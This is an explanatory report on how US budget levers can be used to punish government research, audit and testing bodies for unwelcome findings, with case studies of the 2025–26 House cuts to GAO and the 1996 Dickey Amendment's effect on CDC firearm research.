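# Funding retaliation against government research, investigation and testing bodies after unwelcome findings

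## Who pays for government research and testing, and who can punish it

Governments pay for much of the research, accident investigation and testing that shows whether their own policies work. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that counts jobs, reported weak hiring for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The same day, President Trump said without offering evidence that the numbers were rigged, and ordered that the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired.

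An unwelcome finding, like that jobs report, is a result that damages the policy, record or interests of someone with power over the body that reports it. Funding retaliation means cutting, restricting or threatening a body's money, staff or leadership because of what it found. The hardest part is establishing that motive, since budgets shrink for many reasons unrelated to findings, and the size of a cut doesn't prove why it was made.

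Some of the newest bodies exposed to this kind of pressure are those that test AI models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or harmful behaviour. They include CAISSI, a unit of the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Governments have practical reasons to want bad news from them. Officials who buy AI systems or defend networks against them need to know that a model is dangerous before an attacker uses it, and they shouldn't rely solely on the developer for this information because it has a product to sell.

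### The US budget cycle

The US fiscal year (FY) begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so FY2027 started on 1 October 2026. Congress sets roughly a quarter of federal spending afresh each year (Master, Duke and colleagues, 2026, *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed*). Most of the rest, such as Social Security pensions, continues under standing law. Research money is part of the spending set each year, so Congress must approve a research agency's funding again every year.

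The process starts with the president's budget request. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, can propose any amount for an agency, including zero. Congress can ignore the whole request. A request for zero can still be retaliation, because the definition covers threats, but the request alone doesn't cut any funding.

The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write twelve bills, one for each group of agencies. The few legislators who chair subcommittees have a lot of power over these bills. They can cut an agency's proposed funding, restore money the White House wanted to remove, or add a clause on how the agency may use its money. Other members can try to reverse these changes by amendment, and the other chamber's committee may choose a different amount.

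An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a set sum for a set purpose. It becomes law only when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Either chamber can therefore block a cut, and the minority party in the Senate usually can too, because most spending bills need sixty of the hundred senators to get past a filibuster. The president can veto only a whole bill, so a president who dislikes one clause must accept it or reject the entire bill.

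Congress usually passes its spending bills late. It then passes a stopgap (a continuing resolution), which keeps agencies running at last year's funding levels, apart from listed exceptions, and generally under last year's restrictions. This gives a body under threat a reprieve. If Congress fails to pass even a stopgap, agencies without money must suspend non-essential work. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes two such shutdowns in 2026, the first across several departments until 3 February and the second at Homeland Security alone from 14 February to 30 April.

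The last step is the release of the money. OMB releases each appropriation in portions over the year, and the agency pays its staff and signs its grants. Congress doesn't vote at this stage, so it is the easiest point for the executive to cut funding alone. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits how long a president may withhold money without Congress's approval, but enforcing it can take a lawsuit, and the fiscal year may end before the court rules.

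### A request that Congress did not follow

The FY2026 budget shows how much a request can differ from the result. In May 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2025) asked Congress to cut base non-defence spending, which excludes items such as disaster relief, by 22.6 percent, from $720.5 billion to $557.4 billion. OMB also expected a separate law to provide $43.8 billion for border security and similar purposes. Counting that money, the cut was 16.6 percent. In the covering letter, OMB's director, Russell Vought, argued mainly that much existing spending served "radical gender and climate ideologies" and that state or local governments could provide some of the services better.

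Congress enacted $733 billion in non-defence funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of President Trump's FY 2027 Budget*. That was about $176 billion more than the White House had requested and slightly more than the year before. After inflation, however, non-defence funding fell 1.8 percent, according to *Tight 2026 Non-Defense Funding Rejects Trump's Proposed Deep Cuts* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank that defines the category somewhat differently.

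Congress also rejected most of the cuts proposed for agencies with large research programmes. OMB proposed cutting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) budget from $9.1 billion to $4.2 billion, but Congress approved about $8.8 billion. The proposed cut to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was about 40 percent, but Congress cut its budget by only 0.2 percent.

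Congress sometimes agrees to cuts, however. In its message introducing the 2027 budget, the Office of Management and Budget lists the elimination of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting among the results of the 2026 spending laws. When Congress refuses a cut, the White House can also ask again. In April 2026 the White House (2026) again requested $4.2 billion for the EPA, this time 52 percent below the enacted level.

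The FY2027 request is milder overall, at $660 billion for base non-defence spending, 10 percent less than Congress had just enacted. The House committee approved all twelve of its bills by the end of July. Master and colleagues, who work at the same think tank, estimate that together the bills would make a 6 percent cut after inflation, compared with 13 percent in the president's version. Research would be cut more than average. The House bills would take 20 percent each from the EPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research outside medicine. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last five of its own bills until 16 November.

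None of this had become law by 8 December 2026, three days before the current stopgap was due to expire. That day the House committee's leaders from both parties introduced another stopgap, lasting until 19 March 2027, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*. It would give full-year funding only to Congress, veterans' programmes and military construction. Funding for everything else, including the Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits, would continue at existing levels with few exceptions. Senate leaders wanted a much larger package, so the terms were still open. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, so a different majority from the one that wrote the 20 percent cuts will probably settle the final figures.

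### The levers

People who want to punish a government body for a finding have six main ways to do it. Two require a vote of Congress, and the executive can use the other four on its own, at least for a time.

| Lever | What it does | Does it need a vote of Congress? | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Forbids an agency to use its money for a named purpose | Yes | Either chamber, or a veto of the whole bill |
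| Zeroing out | Leaves a body without funds, so that it must close | Yes; the president can only propose it | Either chamber |
| Layoffs and reorganisation | Removes staff, closes offices or moves a unit elsewhere | Often not | Courts, employment rules, staffing requirements in law |
| Withheld money | Keeps appropriated funds from an agency or its grantees | No, though lawful cancellation does | Courts, spending deadlines in law |
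| Dismissal of the head | Replaces the person who stands behind the results | No | Legal protection for some posts; the Senate can refuse a successor |
| Control of publication | Delays, edits or buries reports, or stops staff from speaking | No | Laws that require publication |

Congress can also use a rider to protect researchers. In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule on federal grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes the rule as letting political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals to fund. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change by citing a decline in proposals with groundbreaking ideas, and said that NSF awards would still be based on merit. The current stopgap bars OMB from putting the rule into effect, and the House's December bill would extend the ban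 to March.

Proposals to eliminate a body's funding usually come with a published reason, which is occasionally a complaint about something that was published. In its FY2026 request, OMB proposed to end the $315 million for the National Endowment for Democracy, which gives grants to political and civic groups abroad, partly on the grounds that the endowment had funded an organisation that, in OMB's account, blacklisted conservative news outlets. Published reasons like this help establish a motive, but measures the executive can take on its own tend to leave less of a record.

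Layoffs are the clearest example of the executive acting without Congress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that in 2025 the administration made the largest one-year cut to the civilian federal workforce since the demobilisation after the Second World War, although the spending law then in force largely continued to fund existing programmes. In response, Congress used the 2026 laws to tell a few departments, including Health and Human Services, to keep enough staff for their legal duties, but it did not forbid further cuts. Reorganisation can have a similar effect without dismissals. Master and colleagues describe plans to close or move offices and research facilities at the Forest Service and elsewhere in the Agriculture Department, which would leave hundreds of scientists and other employees to choose between relocating and quitting.

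Withholding money, or impoundment, takes several forms, the simplest of which is delay. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He did not know the details and said the foundation had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. A more aggressive form is the "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires without a vote while the request is pending. OMB counts $5 billion of foreign aid eliminated this way, in addition to $9 billion in cancellations that Congress approved.

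The executive can even reduce the amount of research while spending the full appropriation. Medical research grants typically run for several years, and the National Institutes of Health ordinarily pays for much of that time from later budgets. In 2025 the administration had the agency set aside more of each new project's future cost at the start. The same sum then supported fewer projects, but the reduction did not show up in the agency's total spending. Congress has since limited the practice.

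That limit is one of several defences in the 2026 laws. Congress made spending instructions that earlier administrations had followed voluntarily legally binding in nearly 60 budget accounts, and it set deadlines for paying out the money for some programmes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which regards many of the administration's actions as illegal, was unsure how well these provisions would work. The House's FY2027 bills contain none of them, according to Master and colleagues. Vought has presented the administration's record as a success, writing that the president had used "every tool in the executive fiscal toolbox" to achieve savings.

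Dismissing the head of a body or withholding its report requires no budget decision, so either can happen very quickly. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer for a four-year term, but that did not prevent her dismissal. A body with strong supporters on the appropriations committees can keep its full budget and still lose its director or its freedom to publish. Spending tables therefore omit much of the retaliation.

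### How Canada and Britain differ

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet normally draws up the budget and its members run the departments that spend it. Only the government can propose new spending. The prime minister's party, alone or with partners, usually has a majority in the lower house. A government that loses the vote on its budget can expect to fall, so its own legislators rarely rebel. In Canada or the UK, a gap like the one between the FY2026 request and the enacted total would almost certainly lead to an election or a new prime minister.

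An American agency that loses an argument inside the White House may still find a sympathetic subcommittee chair who restores its money, perhaps because the laboratory is in the chair's state, but a Canadian laboratory that loses in cabinet has nobody comparable to appeal to. Riders are also largely unnecessary in Canada, because a minister who wants to stop a line of work, or to make scientists ask permission before giving interviews, can have the department order it.

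The control is looser under a minority government, which has to bargain for votes. Canada has had several this century. Parliament can also put a body at arm's length by statute, as Britain did with the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament and not to a minister. UK AISI began as part of a government department, with no statute of its own.

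## How to tell retaliation from an ordinary budget cut

Legislators who cut a body's budget to punish it for a finding rarely say so. They can usually point to the deficit or to an older complaint about the body, and they may believe what they say. The dozens of members on a committee can also vote for the same cut for different reasons. The test is whether legislators would have cut the budget as deeply if the body had reported something else. Nobody can observe that, so outsiders have to infer it from circumstances.

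### Three kinds of case

Retaliation is clearest when a particular finding damaged someone with power over the body and evidence connects that finding to the cut. Erika McEntarfer's dismissal over the July 2025 jobs report easily fits this description.

Standing hostility is long-held opposition to a body's subject or purpose that does not depend on any one finding. It may explain why the White House has repeatedly proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Standing hostility can cost a body as much money as retaliation does. Staff who fear retaliation can protect themselves by softening their reports, but this won't help much against an opponent who wants the body gone whatever it finds.

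Other cuts have no demonstrated link to any finding. Much of the FY2026 budget request belongs in this group, since many of the programmes it would have cut publish no findings. The grouping reflects current evidence, so a case could be reclassified if, for example, a leaked email showed a link.

A politician who has disliked an agency for years may wait for an embarrassing report before attacking it. Anger over one report can also turn into lasting hostility.

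### GAO and the 2025 House bill

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Under the Impoundment Control Act, it must also report money that a president withholds without telling Congress, and it can sue for its release. In January 2025 the Office of Management and Budget froze most federal grants and loans, then withdrew the order two days later. In February GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, told a House committee that if GAO found an impoundment and the money stayed frozen, "we have to go to court", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. By late June GAO had found at least twice that the administration had illegally withheld funds.

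On 26 June the House Appropriations Committee approved a FY2026 bill that would have cut GAO's funding from $811.9 million to $415.4 million and restricted its power to sue. The vote was 34 to 28, along party lines, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). Dodaro estimated that GAO would lose at least 2,200 people, 63 percent of its staff. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, said the "only plausible explanation" was anger at GAO's findings. Other explanations are also plausible, and five tests help to compare them.

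### Timing

A cut that comes soon after an unwelcome finding is more suspicious than one that comes years later. GAO finished its first round of 2025 impoundment investigations in May and June, and a House subcommittee approved the cut on 23 June. The interval may have been even shorter. According to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill*, DeLauro said that David Valadao, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, must have settled most of the bill before a shooting earlier that month.

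The timing of a cut can mislead because Congress writes spending bills at about the same time every year. GAO publishes reports all year, so any cut to its budget will follow some recent finding. Valadao also spoke of "months of hard work" on the bill. If the committee chose the cut before May, GAO's first adverse decision can't have caused it, although Dodaro's warning in February still could have.

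Adriano Espaillat, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed the GAO cut on the agency's nearly 40 open investigations. Cutting an auditor's budget to prevent future findings is slightly different from punishing it for past ones, but the timing would look the same. A long delay between a finding and a cut doesn't rule out retaliation, since an angry legislator may have to wait for the next budget.

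### Treatment of similar bodies

If legislators are only trying to save money, similar bodies should lose similar shares of their budgets. The House Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), gives the amount for each body.

| Body | Proposed change from FY2025 | Approximate percentage |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | −$396.5 million | −49% |
| Library of Congress | −$84.5 million | −10% |
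| Congressional Budget Office | +$2 million | +3% |
| Government Publishing Office | +$3.4 million | +3% |
| House of Representatives | +$106 million | +6% |
| Capitol Police | +$84.4 million | +10% |

The whole bill fell by $51 million, or less than 1 percent, counting an estimate for the Senate's own costs, which the House bill leaves out. Without those costs, it fell by $281.9 million, still much less than GAO's loss alone. The committee therefore gave part of the money it cut from GAO to other parts of Congress.

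This test's weakness is the choice of comparison. No other body in the bill does quite what GAO does. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, is less than a tenth of GAO's size, and a committee looking for large savings has to look at large budgets. The Library of Congress is closer in size, but it had its own conflict with the White House. President Trump had fired its head, Carla Hayden, in May, and its staff had then blocked Justice Department officials from entering the copyright offices. Espaillat argued that the library's cut was political too. If he was right, comparing GAO with the library understates how badly GAO fared.

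An unusually deep cut also doesn't show whether legislators are punishing a body for its findings or have always disliked it, because they would single it out in either case.

### The stated reasons

The committee's summary said that the cut would "curtail the agency's self-directed, liberal initiatives". In a letter to the committee's leaders, reported by MeriTalk, Dodaro replied that laws or requests from Congress and its members accounted for 95 percent of GAO's work, and that the rest was largely about high-risk areas of government. By his figures, self-directed work was about 5 percent of what GAO did, far less than the half of its budget that the committee proposed to cut.

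The committee also had a milder remedy available, an amendment that would have required GAO to notify the appropriations committees before starting work that Congress had not requested and the law did not require. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows that the committee rejected it by voice vote, so there is no record of who opposed it or why.

Tom Cole, the committee's chairman, made a better argument than the one in the summary. He said there was a sense that GAO had "not been as responsive as they should be to the majority in this chamber". Dodaro's 95 percent figure doesn't rebut this, because it includes requests from Democrats. Valadao offered a different reason, that Congress should "lead by example" in reducing spending. That is a respectable reason for a cut, but it doesn't explain why GAO should bear so much of the reduction.

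Other criticism directly concerned GAO's impoundment work. OMB argued that GAO has no authority over the administration because it belongs to the legislative branch. Republicans said in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY26 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* (2025) that they had rejected amendments that would have enabled "partisan lawsuits and reports without accountability".

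GAO's decisions show little sign of partisanship. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, reviewed GAO's mid-2025 decisions and found that some favored the administration and others went against it. GAO cleared the Energy Department over delayed wind-power funding, the Interior Department over a pause in water-recycling grants, and Homeland Security over layoffs in three of its oversight offices. It ruled against the administration over Head Start, which serves low-income children, and over energy grants to schools, though in the schools case it found nothing unlawful in the handling of earlier years' money.

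GAO generally looks at why an agency paused the money, how long the pause lasted and whether the agency then moved to spend it. In 2017 the first Trump administration held up energy research grants to check them against its priorities. GAO cleared that delay because the Energy Department worked through the grants quickly and released nearly all the money. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025), published in September, contrasted this with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had cancelled planned awards and taken back money already paid out, without showing any plan to resume. GAO found violations in three programmes, including one for emergency food and shelter.

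A mixed record doesn't prove that an auditor is neutral, since the right mix of decisions depends on the cases. Several of these decisions also came after the committee's vote, so they can't have influenced it. A weak reason for a cut isn't necessarily dishonest, because politicians often give careless reasons for ordinary cuts. A good reason doesn't rule out retaliation either, since a careful retaliator will find one.

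### Clauses aimed at the disputed work

Section 121 of the House bill would have stopped GAO from suing under the Impoundment Control Act unless both chambers passed a resolution allowing it. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the president's party could have blocked any suit. Democrats tried to remove the section and lost 28 to 34.

This is the strongest evidence of the five. The clause saved little or no money, so a wish to economise can't explain it, and it restricted the power that Dodaro had said he was preparing to use. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, wrote to Congress that GAO had sued under the act only once, in 1975, over housing money withheld by President Ford. A legislator would have had little reason to restrict such a rarely used power until GAO seemed likely to use it.

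A clause like this may still not be retaliation. Some lawmakers may sincerely think that an arm of Congress shouldn't take the president to court without Congress's permission. Others may have disliked the power for decades and seen a chance to remove it, which would be standing hostility.

### What the same people did before

People who tried to cut a body's budget before it published the disputed finding probably have some other motive. The finding is a better explanation if they supported the body until then. GAO's budget, for example, was not usually controversial. The Washington Stand's *GAO Budget Stand-Off* (2025), an analysis in a conservative outlet, called the dispute over it one of the most "unexpected and puzzling" deadlocks in years.

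The same article reports that Trump complained to House Speaker Mike Johnson about GAO's challenges to his impoundments. If true, this would be the closest thing to direct evidence of motive. But the claim deserves little weight, because the article doesn't attribute it to anyone and also states that GAO "went to court" over the impoundments, which conflicts with POGO's account of a single lawsuit half a century ago.

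GAO's longer budget history gives less support to the retaliation theory. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years, although not in response to impoundment findings.

Other changes that happen at the same time can also distort this test. Until January 2025, House Republicans could use GAO to examine a Democratic administration, but after that GAO was examining their own president's. A majority may lose interest in audits once its party holds the White House, whatever the auditors find. Its behaviour would then change at the same time as if it were retaliating.

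### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the tests. In odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

The prior odds express how likely retaliation seemed before anyone looked at the tests. Each likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the cut was retaliation, divided by the chance of seeing it if the cut was not. A ratio above 1 favours retaliation, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation.

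Here "retaliation" means that the House majority would not have cut GAO so deeply without its impoundment findings. "Not retaliation" covers both longstanding hostility to GAO and ordinary reasons for a cut. **All the numbers are invented for illustration.** Suppose that one in five deep cuts to bodies like GAO is retaliation, so the prior odds of retaliation are 1 to 4. Nobody knows the real share, partly because researchers tend to study the cases where retaliation occurred.

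| Evidence | Chance if retaliation | Chance if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut follows a finding within months | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The body fares far worse than similar ones | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The stated reason fits the cut poorly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| A clause restricts the disputed work | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| The same people had not tried this before | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The five ratios multiply to 36. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 36 gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 9/10. The clause is the most informative test, but on its own it would only bring the odds to even.

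The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Posterior odds | Probability of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Prior of 50% | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Prior of 5% | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| The bill contains no such clause | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Ratio for the clause is 2, not 4 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Prior of 5%, and ratio for the clause is 2 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |

If the bill had no clause, the ratio for that test would be 0.6 divided by 0.9, or about 0.67, which is mild evidence against retaliation.

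The clause gets a lower ratio of 2 because of a more serious problem. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent under each explanation. They aren't, so multiplying without an adjustment would count some of the same evidence twice. Once the comparison with similar bodies shows that the committee singled GAO out, an ordinary search for savings becomes unlikely, and the main alternative to retaliation is long-standing hostility. Hostile legislators might well write a clause against lawsuits too, so the clause is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first seemed.

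Retaliation seems the more likely explanation for the 2025 House bill, mainly because of the clause and the size of GAO's cut relative to the rest of the bill. Long-standing hostility to GAO is still a serious alternative. An internal committee email, or a record of the same members proposing a similar cut in 2024, would be more useful than further argument about timing.

### What Congress enacted, and the second attempt

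The Senate committee voted 26 to 1 in July 2025 to keep GAO at $811.9 million. According to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), about a dozen centre-right groups joined Democrats in opposing the House cut, signing a letter that cited GAO's estimate that it returns $123 for every dollar spent. The law of 12 November 2025 kept GAO's funding at that level, unchanged before inflation but well below the $933 million it had requested.

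House Republicans tried again in 2026 with an FY2027 bill that would have cut GAO's funding by $200 million, or 25 percent, to $611.9 million and again restricted its power to sue. POGO and the House Appropriations Committee Democrats estimated that GAO would lose 1,000 or more staff. The bill's total funding stayed at roughly the previous year's level, about $7.3 billion. The full committee approved the bill in May by the same 34 to 28 vote.

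The second proposal adds less evidence about motive than the first. By then GAO had issued more findings against the administration, including the one on FEMA, so the committee may have been reacting to those. But a committee that was hostile to GAO all along would also propose a cut every year.

The Senate again declined to follow. Its November 2026 draft offered GAO the full $860 million it had requested and contained no restriction on lawsuits (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The House's pending December stopgap would give GAO $861 million for the full year (Nehls 2026, *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*).

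GAO's leadership is less secure than its budget. Dodaro's fifteen-year term ended in December 2025, and an acting head has run the office since. Trump chose Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, to replace Dodaro. A 1980 law has a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommend at least three candidates, but *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republican leaders skipped its deliberations. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had submitted separate lists the last time. However, the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates before the parties submitted those lists.

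Paul's committee advanced the nomination by 1 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then kept Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate planned to confirm together, according to Heckman (2026) in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*. Ueland would therefore need a separate vote, which Republicans hoped to hold before the new Congress begins in January.

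## Riders that restrict research: the Dickey Amendment and others

The clause that would have stopped GAO from suing over withheld money was a rider, and the Senate kept it out of the law. A rider that becomes law can restrict a body for decades. The best-known example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, one sentence about gun control in the spending law for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It doesn't mention research, but CDC nearly stopped funding firearms research after Congress passed it.

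### How a rider works

House rules generally bar members from writing new policy into a spending bill but let them limit what the money pays for, which is why so many riders begin with "none of the funds". A member can offer a rider when a committee goes through the bill, and the committee doesn't have to hear from scientists, consult the agency or define its terms. The House subcommittee that funds CDC held no hearing on preventing gun injuries between 1996 and March 2019, according to Rasouli in *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years*. Congress renewed the firearm rider every year during that period.

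A president can't veto a single clause, so blocking a rider means vetoing the whole bill. The Dickey Amendment reached President Clinton in an omnibus spending bill (govinfo, *Public Law 104-208*, 1996), which he signed on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. A veto would have held up the budgets of several departments five weeks before an election and less than a year after a government shutdown.

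A rider normally expires with the fiscal year, but committees usually start from last year's text, so a clause stays until enough members vote to remove it. The Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for most abortions, began in 1976 as one sentence about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. It has lasted ever since, and Brown University (2017) describes how the same restriction spread to the Peace Corps, federal prisons and federal employees' health insurance.

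Riders have legal force. An official who spends money on a forbidden purpose can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries workplace discipline and, for deliberate violations, criminal penalties. Prosecution is unlikely, and agencies have more reason to worry about the appropriations subcommittee, which can write the restriction, complain that the agency has broken it and then set the agency's next budget. Agencies therefore tend to avoid any work that might be seen as breaking the restriction, especially if nobody has told them exactly what it forbids.

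### The 1993 study of guns in the home

The dispute over CDC's firearm research centred on its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control, which also funded work on car crashes, fires, falls and drownings. One CDC-funded study, *Gun ownership as a risk factor for homicide in the home* (Kellermann, Rivara, Rushforth and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), examined whether a gun in the home protects the people who live there or puts them at greater risk.

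It was a case-control study, which starts from people who have suffered some harm and looks back for differences between them and similar people who haven't. The researchers identified 1,860 homicides in the counties containing Memphis, Seattle and Cleveland, 444 of them in the victim's own home. For each victim they interviewed someone who could answer on the dead person's behalf, and looked for a neighbour of the same sex, race and age range to serve as the control. After exclusions and refusals they had 388 matched pairs.

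In a matched design, a pair in which both households had a gun, or neither did, gives no information about guns. The crude odds ratio therefore comes from the remaining pairs:

odds ratio = pairs where only the victim's home had a gun ÷ pairs where only the control's home had one

Proxies reported guns in 45.4 percent of victims' homes and 35.8 percent of controls' homes, and the crude ratio was 1.6. The researchers then adjusted for other differences between the groups. Victims more often rented, lived alone, or lived with someone who used illicit drugs, had an arrest record or had been hurt in a fight in the home. The adjusted ratio was 2.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.4. Adjustment can raise a ratio if, for example, people who rent or live alone are at greater risk but own fewer guns.

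Almost all of the added risk came from killings by relatives or intimate acquaintances. The ratio compares risk between households and does not measure the absolute risk of homicide, which is very low for most households.

Critics soon wrote to the journal. David Litaker, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic, pointed out that proxies had answered for all of the victims but for fewer than half of the controls, so the two sets of answers weren't equivalent. Another physician asked whether guns caused the killings or were a marker for people already thinking about violence. People who have reason to fear an attack may also buy a gun for that reason. Paul Blackman of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main US gun lobby, objected that a study of deaths can't count the times a gun scares off an intruder and nobody dies. He added that the households were unusually troubled, with an arrest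 record in 53 percent of the victims' homes, and that the adjusted result rested on just 17 percent of the homicides in the three areas.

The researchers replied that the same method had linked smoking to lung cancer. If guns gave substantial protection against homicide, by scaring off intruders or in any other way, homes where a homicide occurred should have been less likely to contain a gun, but they were more likely to. Proxies who answered for controls had reported more guns than controls who answered for themselves, so this difference probably didn't inflate the result.

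That reply addresses Litaker's point better than the question of cause, which a case-control study can't settle. *Homicide and Suicide Risks Associated with Firearms in the Home* (Wiebe, 2003) later used national samples to compare 1,720 homicide victims with 8,084 living controls and found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.41. This was still a positive association, but much smaller than the figure that made the 1993 study famous.

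### The campaign against the injury centre

Kellermann had been publishing on guns since the 1980s. He recalled that after the 1993 study, the NRA's research coordinator wrote to tell him that he had "graduated from the public health file" to a file of his own. The anecdote comes from *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* (2017) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the restriction.

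Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, and that year the centre's opponents tried to abolish it. Ten senators, including the majority leader, Bob Dole, wrote that the research promoted "a campaign to reduce lawful firearms ownership in America". The centre survived, and in 1996 its opponents targeted only its firearm research. At a hearing in May, Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican and NRA member, accused the centre's director, Mark Rosenberg, of trying to make it socially unacceptable to own a handgun. Rosenberg later told The Politic, for its article *The Right to Research*, that the NRA had supplied Dickey's questions and that the hearing was "truly an ambush".

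David Obey, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, and Bob Livingston, its Republican chairman, wrote the clause that became law, according to Obey's account in the Congressional Record (1996) for 11 July. The usual story is that Dickey wrote it and attached a cut to it. Obey said that Dickey first offered a subcommittee amendment that purported to end CDC's ability to do research on gun control. Obey voted against it because he thought politicians don't know enough to tell health scientists what to study, and he and Livingston then wrote their milder clause. Dickey's amendment in the full committee dealt only with money. It took $2.6 million from the injury centre, the sum the centre had been spending on firearm research, and gave it to a programme that trains health workers for rural and poor areas.

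Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, and Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, tried to restore the $2.6 million on the House floor. Both said they accepted the clause against promoting gun control and objected only to the cut, but the House rejected their proposal.

The final law gave CDC the $2.6 million back, but Congress earmarked it for another purpose, as Congressional Digest's *Gun Violence Research* (2015) notes. That purpose was traumatic brain injury. CDC's total budget hardly changed, but the firearm programme lost a sum equal to its entire budget.

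Congress extended the same restriction to the whole health department, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from FY2012. This followed a 2009 study, funded by NIH's alcohol institute, of how carrying a gun affects the risk of being shot in an assault. According to *Information Wars Part IV Doing Violence to Sensible Policy on Guns*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, the NRA had apparently lobbied for the extension because of that study.

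### What the clause forbids

The 1996 clause barred CDC from using its "injury prevention and control" money "to advocate or promote gun control". In its report, which explained the bill but wasn't law, the committee acknowledged that CDC might need to collect data on gun violence, and asked for objective research and impartial peer review. It also wrote that it was not CDC's role "to discourage responsible private gun ownership".

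That last phrase was the difficult one. Kellermann and colleagues had concluded that a gun in the home was associated with a higher risk of being killed there, and had advised people not to keep one. A reader who believes the finding may well decide against buying a gun, so the finding itself discourages ownership, however carefully the researchers reached it and whether or not they recommend any law. "Promote" has the same problem, because a legislator can quote the results in support of gun control even if the researcher stops calling for it.

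Lobbying was a much clearer offence, and CDC was already under a general law against it. In the FY2003 spending law, House and Senate negotiators narrowed the clause to roughly that meaning, explaining that its purpose was to stop federal money from being used to lobby for or against specific legislation. CDC passed this on in its *Letter to Grantees*, but also told researchers to avoid even the appearance of using the money in a forbidden way. An official can check whether a grant paid for lobbying but can only guess whether it might look that way to a hostile member of Congress.

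The FY2003 explanation did not restart research, which suggests that the wording was not the only thing stopping it. CDC's funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent between 1996 and 2012, according to a figure from the gun-control group Everytown cited in Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*.

The cut probably explains much of the difference. A vague rule deters less if the worst result of misreading it is a warning. Congress had just cut the exact sum CDC spent on firearms research, a year after an attempt to abolish the whole injury centre. CDC could reasonably expect a similar response to the next unwelcome study, whatever the text permitted. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre at Harvard, said in an interview for *Spending bill's gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018) that CDC always had some flexibility. But he said it knew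 Congress would threaten its budget if a CDC-funded study suggested that more guns were bad for public health.

A rough calculation shows how small that threat could be and still work. In 1996 the injury centre had about $43 million, of which $2.6 million went to firearm research. Suppose its director thought firearm research twice as valuable, dollar for dollar, as anything else the centre could fund, and worried only that it might cost the centre its whole budget. Dropping the subject and spending the money elsewhere yields 43 units of value. Keeping it yields 40.4 + 5.2 = 45.6 units, if the centre survives. The two choices are equal when:

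45.6 × (1 − p) = 43, so p ≈ 0.06

where p is the added chance that the firearm work destroys the centre. Above about 6 percent, even a director who strongly believes in the research should give it up. The doubled value is invented, and Congress had milder punishments available than abolition. But a 6 percent risk would not have seemed far-fetched to someone who had been through 1995.

The clause also gave members of Congress a way to put pressure on research centres without cutting their funding. Rosenberg told The Politic that they could write to a centre and accuse it of breaking the amendment, and that answering might take months of work. A university administrator who wants to avoid such letters can steer researchers towards other subjects.

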